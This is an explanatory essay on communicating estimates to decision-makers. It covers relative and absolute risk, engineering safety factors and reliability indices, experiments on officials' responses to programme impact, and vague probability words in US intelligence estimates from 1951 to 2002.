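# Communicating Capability and Safety-Margin Estimates to Decision-Makers

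## Estimates, ratios and safety margins

Organisations that run dangerous or powerful technology depend on estimates, which are judgements of unknown quantities or probabilities based on incomplete evidence. An estimate might concern how many missiles a rival will have in five years, how often a reactor core will melt, or how much an AI model helps a novice with a dangerous task. The people who act on estimates are rarely the analysts who produce them. These decision-makers, who may be presidents, chief executives, regulators or boards, usually see a much shorter version than the analyst wrote.

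The short form of an estimate can be a ratio ("three times the baseline"), a verbal probability ("serious possibility"), or a headline figure, the number from an analysis that people repeat in summaries and briefings. Psychologists, statisticians and engineers have studied how much people still understand when an estimate is shortened. Their vocabulary lets people ask whether a bad decision came from bad analysis, bad presentation, or neither.

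### From the analyst to the decision

Suppose an engineer estimates from this year's tests that a relief valve in a chemical plant will fail to open 2 times in every 10,000 demands. Her evidence is thin, so she attaches an uncertainty interval of 0.5 to 8 failures per 10,000, the range of values that the evidence leaves plausible. Last year's figure, her baseline for measuring change, was 1 in 10,000. She assumes that crews service the valve on schedule. A colleague who reviewed her work disagrees with the result because the tests took place in summer and he suspects that cold makes the valve stick.

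A manager condenses her twelve pages into one line: "The estimated failure rate has doubled, from 1 to 2 in 10,000." This leaves out the colleague's dissent and the interval, 0.5 to 8. Since 1 lies well inside that range, the rate may not have risen at all. On the slide for the executive committee, the line becomes "valve failures have doubled", which omits the baseline and makes an estimated rate sound like a count of real events. When the committee votes on a replacement programme, nobody asks whether crews still service the valve on schedule, because nobody in the room knows that the estimate depends on it.

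The interval and the assumptions convey different kinds of uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it. The engineer's range expresses direct uncertainty. A manager who accurately copied out "0.5 to 8" would still have left out the summer tests, which bear on indirect uncertainty.

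*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment on how information changes as people pass it on, using 15 chains of up to ten people each. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent, and described the risks in conversation to a second person, who told a third, and so on down the chain. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 separate items. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the last, all distorted. Speakers also added seven items, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, the heaviest losses came at the first two positions; after that, an item had about a one in five chance of being lost at each step. Speakers who thought triclosan riskier tended to drop the reassuring statements and keep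 the alarming ones, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

The participants were lay people talking freely, with no document to pass on, so the rates do not apply to an office where the full analysis is attached. The early losses are more relevant, since an official chain may have only three or four links.

Some of the pressure to shorten comes from the reader. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* (2009) says that most policy-makers feel more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers, but that a long list of every possible uncertainty does not serve them either. It advises picking out the uncertainties that bear on the decision. According to a National Academies volume on science communication, the economist Charles Manski calls policy analysis that gives no limits at all "incredible certitude".

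### Ratios and absolute differences

"Valve failures have doubled" expresses a ratio, which is one quantity divided by another. An absolute difference is one quantity minus another, in the original units. If the baseline is *p* and the ratio is *r*, the absolute difference is *p* × (*r* − 1), so a reader who knows only *r* cannot calculate the difference.

The valve went from 1 to 2 failures in 10,000 demands. If a second valve went from 10 to 20 failures in 100 demands, its failure rate would also have doubled, and the slide would read the same. But over 10,000 demands, the first valve would fail one more time than before, and the second would fail 1,000 more times. A committee might reasonably leave the first valve in place and shut down the plant for the second.

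In 1995, media reports and letters to doctors in the United Kingdom announced that third-generation contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was 0.014%, or about 1.4 extra cases per 10,000 women. After the warnings, many women stopped taking the pill, and *Words or numbers?*, a systematic review of how written health information describes side effects, links the scare to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

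Absolute differences can also mislead. If the first valve's failure rate doubled every year, it would pass 1 in 10 in the tenth year, yet the increases in the first three years would be only 1, 2 and 4 failures per 10,000, which seem negligible. When a quantity grows by multiplication, the ratio shows the danger more clearly. The reader needs both numbers, or the baseline and either one of them.

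People who are given only a ratio guess the baseline. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, using a live BBC News story from March 2019 about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some visitors read that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, while others read that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Among the 1,093 people in the analysis, those who had seen only the percentage gave median guesses of 17 and 9 in 100 for the two risks, close to the true figures. But individual guesses were much less accurate. The median error on the higher risk was 11 percentage points, compared with zero for readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to recall them. About four in five participants had a university degree, so the sample was hardly innumerate. An accurate median across many readers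 also doesn't help an organisation that relies on one chief executive's guess.

Describing the same facts in different words can change what people choose as well as what they believe, which psychologists call a framing effect. Farmer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which doctors judged a new drug that reduced mortality but had more side effects than existing ones. When the doctors saw the benefit as an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points, 68% agreed that the drug was effective, compared with 94% when they saw it as a relative reduction. A strict framing effect requires that both descriptions contain the same facts. A ratio without its baseline omits one of them, so part of any shift in choice may come from missing information, which is easier to correct by supplying the baseline.

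### Safety factors and safety margins

Engineers compare the same two quantities as a ratio and as a difference. The safety factor is the load a system can bear divided by the load it is expected to bear. The safety margin is the distance between the system's expected state and the point at which it becomes unsafe. A cable that can hold 3 tonnes and will normally carry 1 tonne has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 2 tonnes.

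Engineers use a safety factor because they know neither the strength of a structure nor its load exactly. Materials vary from sample to sample, loads exceed forecasts, and design calculations simplify reality. A textbook quoted in Elishakoff's NASA report *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (2001) suggests "factor of ignorance" as a better name. But the factor does not measure how uncertain strength and load are. That requires knowing the spread of each around its mean.

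Let *R* be the capacity of the cable and *S* the load on it, and treat both as independent and normally distributed, that is, scattered around their means in the familiar bell curve. The cable fails when *S* exceeds *R*, so the quantity to watch is the safety margin *R* − *S*. Its mean is the difference of the two means. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) is the sum of the two variances. Dividing the mean margin by its standard deviation gives the reliability index:

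β = (mean *R* − mean *S*) / √(var *R* + var *S*)

The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the expected state and failure. A table in Duke University's course notes *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) converts β into probabilities of failure. A β of 3.09 means 1 failure in 1,000, and a β of 4.75 means 1 in a million.

When the means are 3 and 1, their difference is 2. If each standard deviation is 10% of its mean, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1, the variances sum to 0.10, and β is 2 divided by 0.316, or about 6.3. If each is 50% of its mean, the standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5, the variances sum to 2.5, and β is 2 divided by 1.58, or about 1.26.

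| Standard deviation, as a share of each mean | Ratio of the means | β | Probability of failure | Weak-case capacity divided by heavy-case load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 6.3 | about 1 in 10 billion | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3 | 3.2 | about 1 in 1,300 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.1 | about 1 in 57 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.26 | about 1 in 10 | 0.3 |

Every row has a "safety factor of three", the phrase NASA used for the seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. The last column shows the characteristic safety factor, a stricter definition that Elishakoff also gives. It divides the capacity that only 5% of cables fall below by the load that only 5% of loads exceed. By that definition, the bottom row has a factor of 0.3. An engineer could truthfully report either number as "the safety factor", so the listener needs to know which definition was used.

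Adding strength can't always make a cable safe enough. Elishakoff shows that if the spread in capacity stays a fixed percentage of the mean, β can never rise above 1 divided by that percentage, however large the safety factor. At 50% the limit is 2, so the probability of failure never drops below about 1 in 44. Lowering it further requires reducing the spread, by testing the cable or making it more consistently.

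The ceiling depends on the bell curve, which at a spread of 50% gives the cable about a 2% chance of having negative strength. Engineers often prefer a lognormal distribution because it excludes negative values. Using one removes the ceiling and also changes the failure probabilities. With the same means and spreads, the probability in the bottom row falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. In the top row it falls from about 1 in 10 billion to roughly 3 in a million billion, a more than ten thousandfold change due only to the choice of curve. Very small failure probabilities are therefore much less certain than they look. In the *Reliability* chapter of its model code, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) has designers calculate failure probabilities from standardised types of distribution, which at least makes the indices of different designs comparable.

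Even a sound failure probability is incomplete. Broccardo and Royset point out in *Beyond the Design Point* that two systems with the same probability can fail by different mechanisms and with very different severity.

### Wrong, badly conveyed or ignored

When a decision based on an estimate turns out badly, the estimate may have been wrong, someone may have communicated a correct estimate badly, or the decision-maker may have disregarded a well-communicated one. These cases look alike afterwards, but identifying each requires different evidence.

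A single outcome seldom proves an estimate wrong, since an event given a 10% chance will sometimes happen. Many forecasts together can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Communicating Uncertainty*, Baruch Fischhoff's 2012 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts two records. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from foreign-policy experts over many years and found them generally overconfident, while Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American rain forecasts were well calibrated. Intervals can be checked in a similar way. If experts give ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and more than 10% of the true values fall outside, the ranges are too narrow.

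To show that analysts conveyed a sound estimate badly, one needs to know what they meant and what their readers understood. In October 2005, when avian flu was spreading, Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts how likely the H5N1 virus was to start passing efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. Technology experts, who had been following the same alarm from outside, gave higher figures. Fischhoff guesses that they saw how worried the health experts were and inferred a high probability, when the health experts were worried because they expected the disease to kill about 15% of those who caught it. He adds that the 10% figure appeared nowhere in the extensive coverage of the virus.

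Anyone who claims that a decision-maker ignored a clear estimate needs a record showing that the decision-maker received and understood it. Even then, the decision-maker may not be at fault. Someone can accept a well-understood risk because the alternatives are worse, or because the estimate bears on only one of several goals. Leaders may also have less respectable motives. Fischhoff notes that they may feign confidence to win a political debate, or hesitancy to escape responsibility.

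A single case can involve more than one of these faults. A poor summary can also accompany a poor decision without causing it, if the decision-maker would have made the same choice with a good summary. Showing that the presentation mattered requires some evidence of what would have happened with a better one, and historical records often lack it.

### What experts owe decision-makers

Fischhoff argues that experts have a duty to inform decision-makers candidly about what they know and what they do not. In his view, knowledge has little practical value to people who cannot tell how sound it is, and it may do harm if it gives them unwarranted confidence. Experts do not meet this duty through good analysis alone, or by giving a full account that the recipient misreads. In an article for SciDev.Net, Fischhoff asks experts to test a draft on readers, then revise and retest it until people understand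 it well enough to choose soundly.

Most of the 2012 essay concerns why experts communicate uncertainty poorly. Some think that putting a number on their doubt would make it look more precise than it is. Fischhoff replies that without a number, decision-makers have to guess how uncertain the expert is, and may guess wrong. Others leave out caveats that everyone in their field knows, forgetting that the reader is not in the field. Many expect a lay audience to misunderstand probabilities. Fischhoff thinks they often misplace the blame, and that the confusion can come from a vaguely defined event rather than the number. People have a feeling for "70%", but many do not know whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the share of the area that will get rain, the share of hours with rain, or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station, which is the meaning used in the United States. Some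 experts also expect to be punished for candour, and others have never learned a standard way of expressing doubt.

He also gives decision-makers duties. They should tell experts what they are deciding, which options are open and what they currently believe, because an analyst who does not know the decision cannot tell which uncertainties matter to it. They should insist on standard forms, such as numeric probabilities for well-defined events, or low, middle and high values for an unknown quantity. They should also protect people who report doubt through personnel policies that reward calibration over bravado.

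The essay, by a leading researcher, argues for these measures but does not test them. Its weakest point is probably the protection of candid experts, because it relies on leaders to reward people whose doubts make the leaders' own plans harder to defend. Fischhoff says that experts who are not sure they report to good decision-makers need to be assured of protection before they speak.

Decision-makers may also reject a probability estimate. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises on risks in food, has faced the complaint that its clients want to hear "safe" or "not safe" and have no use for a probability of being safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) argues in reply that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. If that level is defined, the scientists can give an unqualified yes or no.

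## How relative and absolute figures change officials' choices

Most experiments on ratios and absolute differences test patients, doctors or the general public. Officials spend public money, and many of them read figures as part of their job, so they might be less easily misled by a format that makes a result look better. Two experiments, one in England and one in the United States, tested people whose work involved public budgets.

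### One trial result in four formats

In the mid-1990s, health authorities in England bought hospital and community services for people in their areas. Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995), in *Evidence based purchasing*, sent a postal questionnaire to 182 executive and non-executive members of 13 of these authorities. They asked how willing the members would be to fund mammography, which screens women for breast cancer, and cardiac rehabilitation, which helps people recover from heart disease.

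The researchers expressed each programme's results in four ways, so the members saw what looked like four versions of the programme with different results. The four measures were the relative risk reduction (the share by which the programme cuts the risk), the absolute risk reduction (the difference between the risk with and without the programme), the proportion of patients who stay free of the event, and the number needed to treat (how many people must go through the programme for one of them to avoid the event).

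Fahey and colleagues found that, for both programmes, members gave significantly higher scores to the relative risk reduction than to the other formats. The gap was wider for mammography, where the event (death from breast cancer) is rarer.

Rarity matters because a large relative reduction in a rare outcome can be a small absolute one. *Misleading communication of risk* (Gigerenzer, Wegwarth and Feufel, 2010) traces a well-known claim about mammography to its source. Reviews in 1996 and 2002 reported that screening cut breast cancer deaths by 24% and 21%, and health pamphlets and websites then advertised a benefit of 20% or 25%. In absolute terms, deaths fell from about five to about four in every 1,000 women. The table below shows those two numbers in all four formats, alongside an example from *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), a review by Cochrane,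 an international network that assesses medical evidence. In that example, an osteoporosis drug cuts the risk of a hip fracture over three years from 10% to 5%.

| Format | Calculation | Mammography (5 to 4 in 1,000) | Fracture drug (100 to 50 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | difference ÷ baseline | 20% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | baseline − new risk | 0.1 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
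| Proportion free of the event | 100% − risk, before and after | 99.5% to 99.6% | 90% to 95% |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ absolute risk reduction | 1,000 | 20 |

The absolute reduction equals the relative reduction multiplied by the baseline. The relative figure is ten times the absolute one for the fracture drug, where the baseline is 10%, and 200 times for mammography, where it is 0.5%. The analyst's choice of figure therefore affects a reader's impression more when the event is rarer.

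The experiment could not establish which score was right, since a member might reasonably have thought either programme worth a great deal or very little. But a member who scored the same result differently in different formats must have been wrong at least once. All the versions were in the same questionnaire, so members could compare them, but a committee given a single summary cannot.

### Framing or missing information

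A reader can work out the other three formats from "99.5% to 99.6%" but not from "20%" alone, so the missing baseline, rather than framing in the strict sense, may explain some of the gap between the scores.

*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* reports an experiment in which general practitioners were much less willing to take medication when the question included the baseline risk. The doctors imagined being a 55-year-old woman. When asked whether they would take medication to cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 90 of 132 (68%) said yes. When asked whether they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 25 of 136 (18%) did. Going from 98% to 99% also halves the risk, from 2% to 1%, but this wording lets the reader see how small the risk was to begin with.

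Comparing the absolute risk reduction with the number needed to treat is a cleaner test. Each is 1 divided by the other, so any difference in response must come from the wording. The Cochrane review pooled 83 comparisons from 35 studies and measured differences between formats in standard deviations. In the table, a positive number means the first format scored higher.

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
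|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

If responses follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means the typical reader of the relative figure is more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who read the absolute one. The bottom row compares two formats that give the same information. Readers thought the benefit was larger when it was presented as an absolute reduction, but they were almost equally persuaded by both formats. This suggests that wording alone influences choices less than switching to a ratio, which also changes the information.

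Individual studies are less consistent. *What do we know about communicating risk?*, a 2008 review, describes patients with high blood pressure who rarely refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative risk reduction. Refusals rose to 23% with the absolute risk reduction and 32% with the number needed to treat, although those two figures are equivalent.

The Cochrane reviewers found no difference overall between health professionals and consumers, so medical training did not seem to protect people from the effect. They also reported that none of their 35 studies involved policy makers, so they must have either left out the health authority experiment or not counted its participants as policy makers. More recently, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 100 studies in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* and found the same general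 pattern, with relative differences influencing people more than absolute ones.

An analyst can also mix formats, using a ratio for one side of a decision and absolute figures for the other. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* reports a survey about a treatment that lowered the risk of heart disease but raised the risk of breast cancer. 62.8% of respondents recommended the treatment when they read that the heart risk fell "by more than half" and the cancer risk rose from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The share was 31.3% when they read that the heart risk fell from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500 and the cancer risk "doubles".

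With full figures on both sides, 42.9% recommended it. Those figures imply 30 fewer cases of heart disease per 10,000 people and one more case of breast cancer. The two diseases are not equally feared or equally deadly, so the number of cases alone does not determine the right choice. Still, most people did not recommend it despite the thirtyfold difference, so people may respond weakly to the size of an effect even when they have the numbers.

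### How much more officials would pay for a larger effect

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, measured how US federal employees respond to a programme's impact. They worked with the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a government unit that tests how well public programmes work. The researchers contacted 1,469 people whose jobs involved evidence or funding decisions, and 191 people from 22 agencies took part between May and October 2021, according to the office's *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*.

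Each official read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one from their department's budget. The researchers randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome, such as vaccination, or only an intermediate step, such as clicking a link. They combined these features into one measure of impact, in person-years.

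The researchers then estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in the value officials put on a programme for each 1% change in its impact, at 0.33 (90% uncertainty interval 0.21 to 0.45). An elasticity of 1 would mean that officials valued programmes in proportion to their impact. If the elasticity is the same at every scale, officials would value a programme with ten times the impact only about 2.1 times as much (10^0.33).

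The officials in the experiment responded more to how long a programme's effects lasted (an elasticity of 0.58) than to how many people it reached (0.24). The economist Markus Goldstein discusses the experiment in the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, using the example of a vaccination programme that could reach 100,000 people instead of 1,000. At an elasticity of 0.24, officials would pay about three times as much to reach 100 times as many people.

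A low elasticity need not be a mistake. An official may get some fixed benefit from launching any new programme, whatever its size, or may care about who benefits as well as how many. Toma and Bell separate such preferences from the difficulty of the judgement with a simple model. If *m* is the programme's true impact and *p* is the official's starting guess, the impact as the official perceives it is

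*m̂* = λ*m* + (1 − λ)*p*

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how far the evidence moves the official away from the guess. If the official then gives impact a weight *w* in the decision, a change in true impact affects the final value by *w* × λ. An official who cares little about impact has a low *w*, and one who cares but struggles to interpret the figures has a low λ. The elasticity alone cannot tell them apart.

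Toma and Bell made the judgement easier and did not try to change what officials wanted. If officials' choices depended only on their preferences, figures that are easier to judge should not change those choices.

Their first decision aid put two similar programmes side by side on one screen. It draws on research into joint and separate evaluation, which found that people give more weight to hard-to-judge features when they see the options together. An official may not know whether 4,000 people is a lot for a programme to reach, but can see that it is small compared with another programme's 40,000.

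The second aid, an impact calculator, converted total cost into an annual cost per person affected. For instance, a programme that costs $600,000 and helps 1,000 people for three years costs $200 per person per year. Officials could have done this calculation themselves, because the descriptions already contained all the numbers.

The side-by-side display raised the elasticity by 0.26, to 0.59, and the calculator raised it by 0.20, to 0.53. Officials also felt more certain of their answers. This is good evidence that difficulty accounts for part of the weak response. Both elasticities remained well below 1, so preferences or some remaining difficulty may explain the rest. Participants who saw two programmes that differed mainly in impact may also have inferred that the researchers wanted them to notice impact, which could explain part of the side-by-side result. This concern applies less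 to the calculator, although it also draws attention to cost per person.

Goldstein notes that the aids worked by lowering the value officials put on low-impact programmes. A weak programme therefore looks best on its own, which gives its sponsors a reason to present it that way. He also reports that after using an aid, officials were no more sensitive to impact when they judged programmes without one. An organisation that wanted the improvement would have to supply the comparison every time. The Office of Evaluation Sciences suggests describing existing programmes alongside a new proposal, or deciding on several proposals on the same day.

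Toma and Bell ran a similar experiment with 500 members of the US public, whose elasticity was 0.21. Showing both aids together raised it by 0.39, roughly the sum of their separate effects. The researchers also asked this group how much people's valuations change when impact rises tenfold. The most common answer was ten times, so people seem to expect valuations to rise in proportion to impact, even though their own do not.

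The federal sample probably overstates how well officials use evidence. Only 13% of those contacted took part, and many joined through colleagues who run evaluations, so they may have been unusually interested in evidence. The median participant finished in 23 minutes, so the answers are closer to first impressions than to considered budget decisions. The programmes were also hypothetical, and a wrong choice had no political consequences.

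### Politicians, boards and real decisions

The closest evidence on elected politicians concerns their access to research rather than its format. Toma and Bell describe work by Hjort and colleagues (2021) in Brazil, which found that mayors wanted information about how well programmes worked and that giving them evaluations could affect which policies they adopted. Toma and Bell call the effects arguably modest. These findings do not show whether a ratio would have influenced the mayors more than an absolute figure.

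The health authority members are the closest match to company directors, since their boards also combined executives with outside members. But they answered alone and by post. In a meeting, a numerate colleague could change everyone's view by asking for the baseline, or a confident one could persuade the others by repeating the most impressive percentage.

Evidence from medicine gives some reason to expect smaller effects in practice. McGettigan, Sly and colleagues (1999), in *The effects of information framing on the practices of physicians*, reviewed 12 articles on randomised trials with doctors and found many methodological shortcomings. In simple scenarios, doctors viewed relative reductions most favourably. But the effect shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when other factors were involved, including costs, the risk of causing harm, the doctors' clinical experience and their existing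 opinions of a treatment. None of the studies examined what doctors did with real patients. Twelve years later, the Cochrane reviewers also found no comparison that measured behaviour.

Budget meetings involve many such considerations, especially cost, but board members often lack the direct experience that helped doctors resist a flattering figure. The experiments therefore cannot show how large the effect would be in a boardroom.

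Officials often make decisions without any figure that could be presented in relative or absolute terms. *Are decisions by purchasers in an English health district evidence-based?* examined 124 decisions, two-thirds of which concerned the organisation of care. Research evidence existed for 48.4% of them, supporting the decision in 33.9% of cases and being equivocal or unfavourable in the other 14.5%. Black (2001) argued more broadly that research had little direct influence on health service policy, and that researchers should stop assuming that evidence leads directly to decisions. If he was right, many decisions of that period would have been the same whether officials saw relative or absolute figures.

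Toma and Bell gave high-ranking federal employees a list of ten practical barriers to using evidence, including lack of time and lack of funding. The employees most often chose uncertainty about how to turn evidence into action and difficulty interpreting what it implied.

### When a ratio is the better number

Analysts still have reason to use ratios. A health authority usually has to apply the results of a trial done elsewhere to its own population, which may be older, poorer or sicker. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* (Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2013) explains that relative effects are, on average, more consistent across populations than absolute ones.

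*Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a hypothetical treatment that lowers everyone's risk by 25%. Across the whole trial, risk falls from 8% to 6%, so the number needed to treat is 50. But the number is 20 for high-risk patients and 100 for typical patients. These numbers imply that risk falls from 20% to 15% in the high-risk group and from 4% to 3% in the typical group.

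Suppose an authority serves only typical patients, whose baseline risk is 4%. If it applies the trial's absolute reduction of 2 percentage points, it will expect a fall from 4% to 2%, which is twice the true benefit. If it applies the trial's relative reduction of 25%, it will correctly expect a fall to 3%. An authority with only high-risk patients would underestimate the benefit if it used the absolute figure, expecting a reduction of 2 points instead of 5.

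The ratio is thus more useful for applying a result to a new setting, while officials there should base their decision on the absolute difference. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, draw a similar distinction for trials of heart and kidney drugs. They call relative measures essential for estimating effects but want trials to report absolute reductions as well, because the benefit to patients also depends on their baseline risk, how long the trial followed them and how it defined the outcome.

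Ratios tend to stay constant across groups, but the ratio of the risks of an event and the ratio of the chances of avoiding it cannot both do so. In the example above, the risk of the event falls by 25% in both groups. The chance of avoiding the event rises from 80% to 85% in the high-risk group, a relative gain of about 6%, but from 96% to 97% in the typical group, a relative gain of about 1%. Only data can show which of the two ratios carries over from one group to another.

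The baseline also limits how large a ratio can be, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A training course that triples the share of beginners who complete a task, from 5% to 15%, cannot triple the success rate of people who already manage 40%. The same limit applies to the uplift ratios that AI developers report, so readers can infer little about experts from a ratio measured on novices unless they also know the experts' baseline.

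## Words for odds in US intelligence estimates, 1951 to 2011

American presidents have often had to make decisions without numerical odds, because intelligence analysts usually express odds in words such as "likely." Readers have to decide for themselves what number the word means, and different readers choose different numbers.

### "Serious possibility", 1951

Yugoslavia's communist government broke with Stalin in 1948, and by early 1951 officials in Washington feared that its Soviet-aligned neighbours would invade. In March the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a report of their joint view for the president and senior officials. It concluded that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

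A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that drafted the estimate, what odds those words stood for. Kent recounts in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had approved the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

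The colleagues' answers troubled Kent more than the chairman's surprise. The board had agreed on a phrase but not on the odds it meant, so it had no single estimate to communicate. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same problem.

No attack came, but that does not prove the 65% estimate was wrong. Kent describes no decision that depended on the phrase, and the policy planners learned what he meant by it only because their chairman happened to ask.

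Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, then tried to fix the meaning of such phrases. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On their second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five levels:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
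| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

The scale of odds left out "possible." Analysts were to use the word only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could judge, much as AI developers now write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Analysts were also never to attach an adjective to it, as in "serious possibility," because the adjective hints at odds without stating them.

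Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out that Kent's scale has gaps and that he did no systematic research on how people understood the phrases. An analyst who thought the chance was 15% had no phrase to use, since "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%. Kent was also slightly inconsistent, listing "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which his table puts at 30%, but telling readers that "unlikely" means a chance of about one in four.

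The agencies never adopted the scale. Some officials pinned copies to their office walls, while others laughed at it. Kent called his most determined opponents "poets". One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the words, and Kent conceded that they had a point. His fellow "mathematicians" disagreed about definitions. Photo interpreters, for instance, used "possible" to mean roughly what Kent called "probable".

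Kent also writes that his office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case someone detached the tables from the text, the office printed a warning across them in red not to use them without the full caveats.

### "A fair chance", 1961

Early in 1961 the CIA was planning to land Cuban exiles near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's southern coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, assessed the plan for the new Kennedy administration. They approved their evaluation on 3 February, according to a National Security Archive chronology reposted by the A-Mark Foundation. The evaluation concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

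The text in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba* gives several warnings before that verdict. Success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. The Chiefs knew the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports, and they wanted a team of officers to inspect the force. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* adds that the Chiefs assumed significant local support within the first two days. But they also wrote that even an unsuccessful landing could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow, which made failure look less serious.

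Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that "fair" had meant odds of about 30 to 70, and that he had expected readers to take it as "not too good" (*Bay of Pigs*, 1979). This evidence is thin, because Gray was recalling the phrase some 18 years after a famous failure, when he had reason to want his doubts on record, and the evaluation itself contains no number. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the phrase's author had slightly different odds in mind, three to one against.

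The Chiefs' "fair" rating was for the Trinidad plan, which nobody carried out. Kennedy wanted a less conspicuous landing, and in mid-March the Chiefs picked the Bay of Pigs from three alternatives. According to the chronology on the A-Mark Foundation site, they thought none of the three was as feasible, or as likely to achieve the objective, as the Trinidad plan. If "fair" meant 30%, they must have thought the actual invasion had a lower chance. About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days.

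Gray's recollection covers only what the writers meant by "fair". To show that the vague word led to disaster, as people often claim, a historian would also need evidence that Kennedy took it to mean much better than 30%, and that he would have cancelled the landing if he had seen the number. Kennedy had other reasons to go ahead, including the CIA's advocacy of a plan it had begun under his predecessor.

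### Firm judgments on Iraqi weapons, 2002

In September 2002, as the Bush administration sought authority from Congress to use force against Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks. The classified text, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, was more than 90 pages long and opened with a few pages of key judgments. The first paragraph stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and said that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked.

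Some agencies disagreed with parts of the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not show that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to build nuclear weapons. The first paragraph pointed to this dissent, but its text came at the end of the key judgments. The bureau also considered reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this view appeared much further back, in an annex. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, doubted that a batch of aluminium tubes Iraq had bought was meant for enriching uranium. The Air Force, which flew drones itself, doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

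Days later the CIA published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, that followed the key judgments closely but left out many of their qualifications:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical stockpile | Little specific information; probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
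| Aluminium tubes | Names the agencies that dissent | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Drones | Names the Air Force as dissenting | Gives the view of "most analysts" |

The paper said that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, without mentioning that they included the government's own centrifuge experts. Members of the public therefore had no way to judge how much weight the disagreement deserved.

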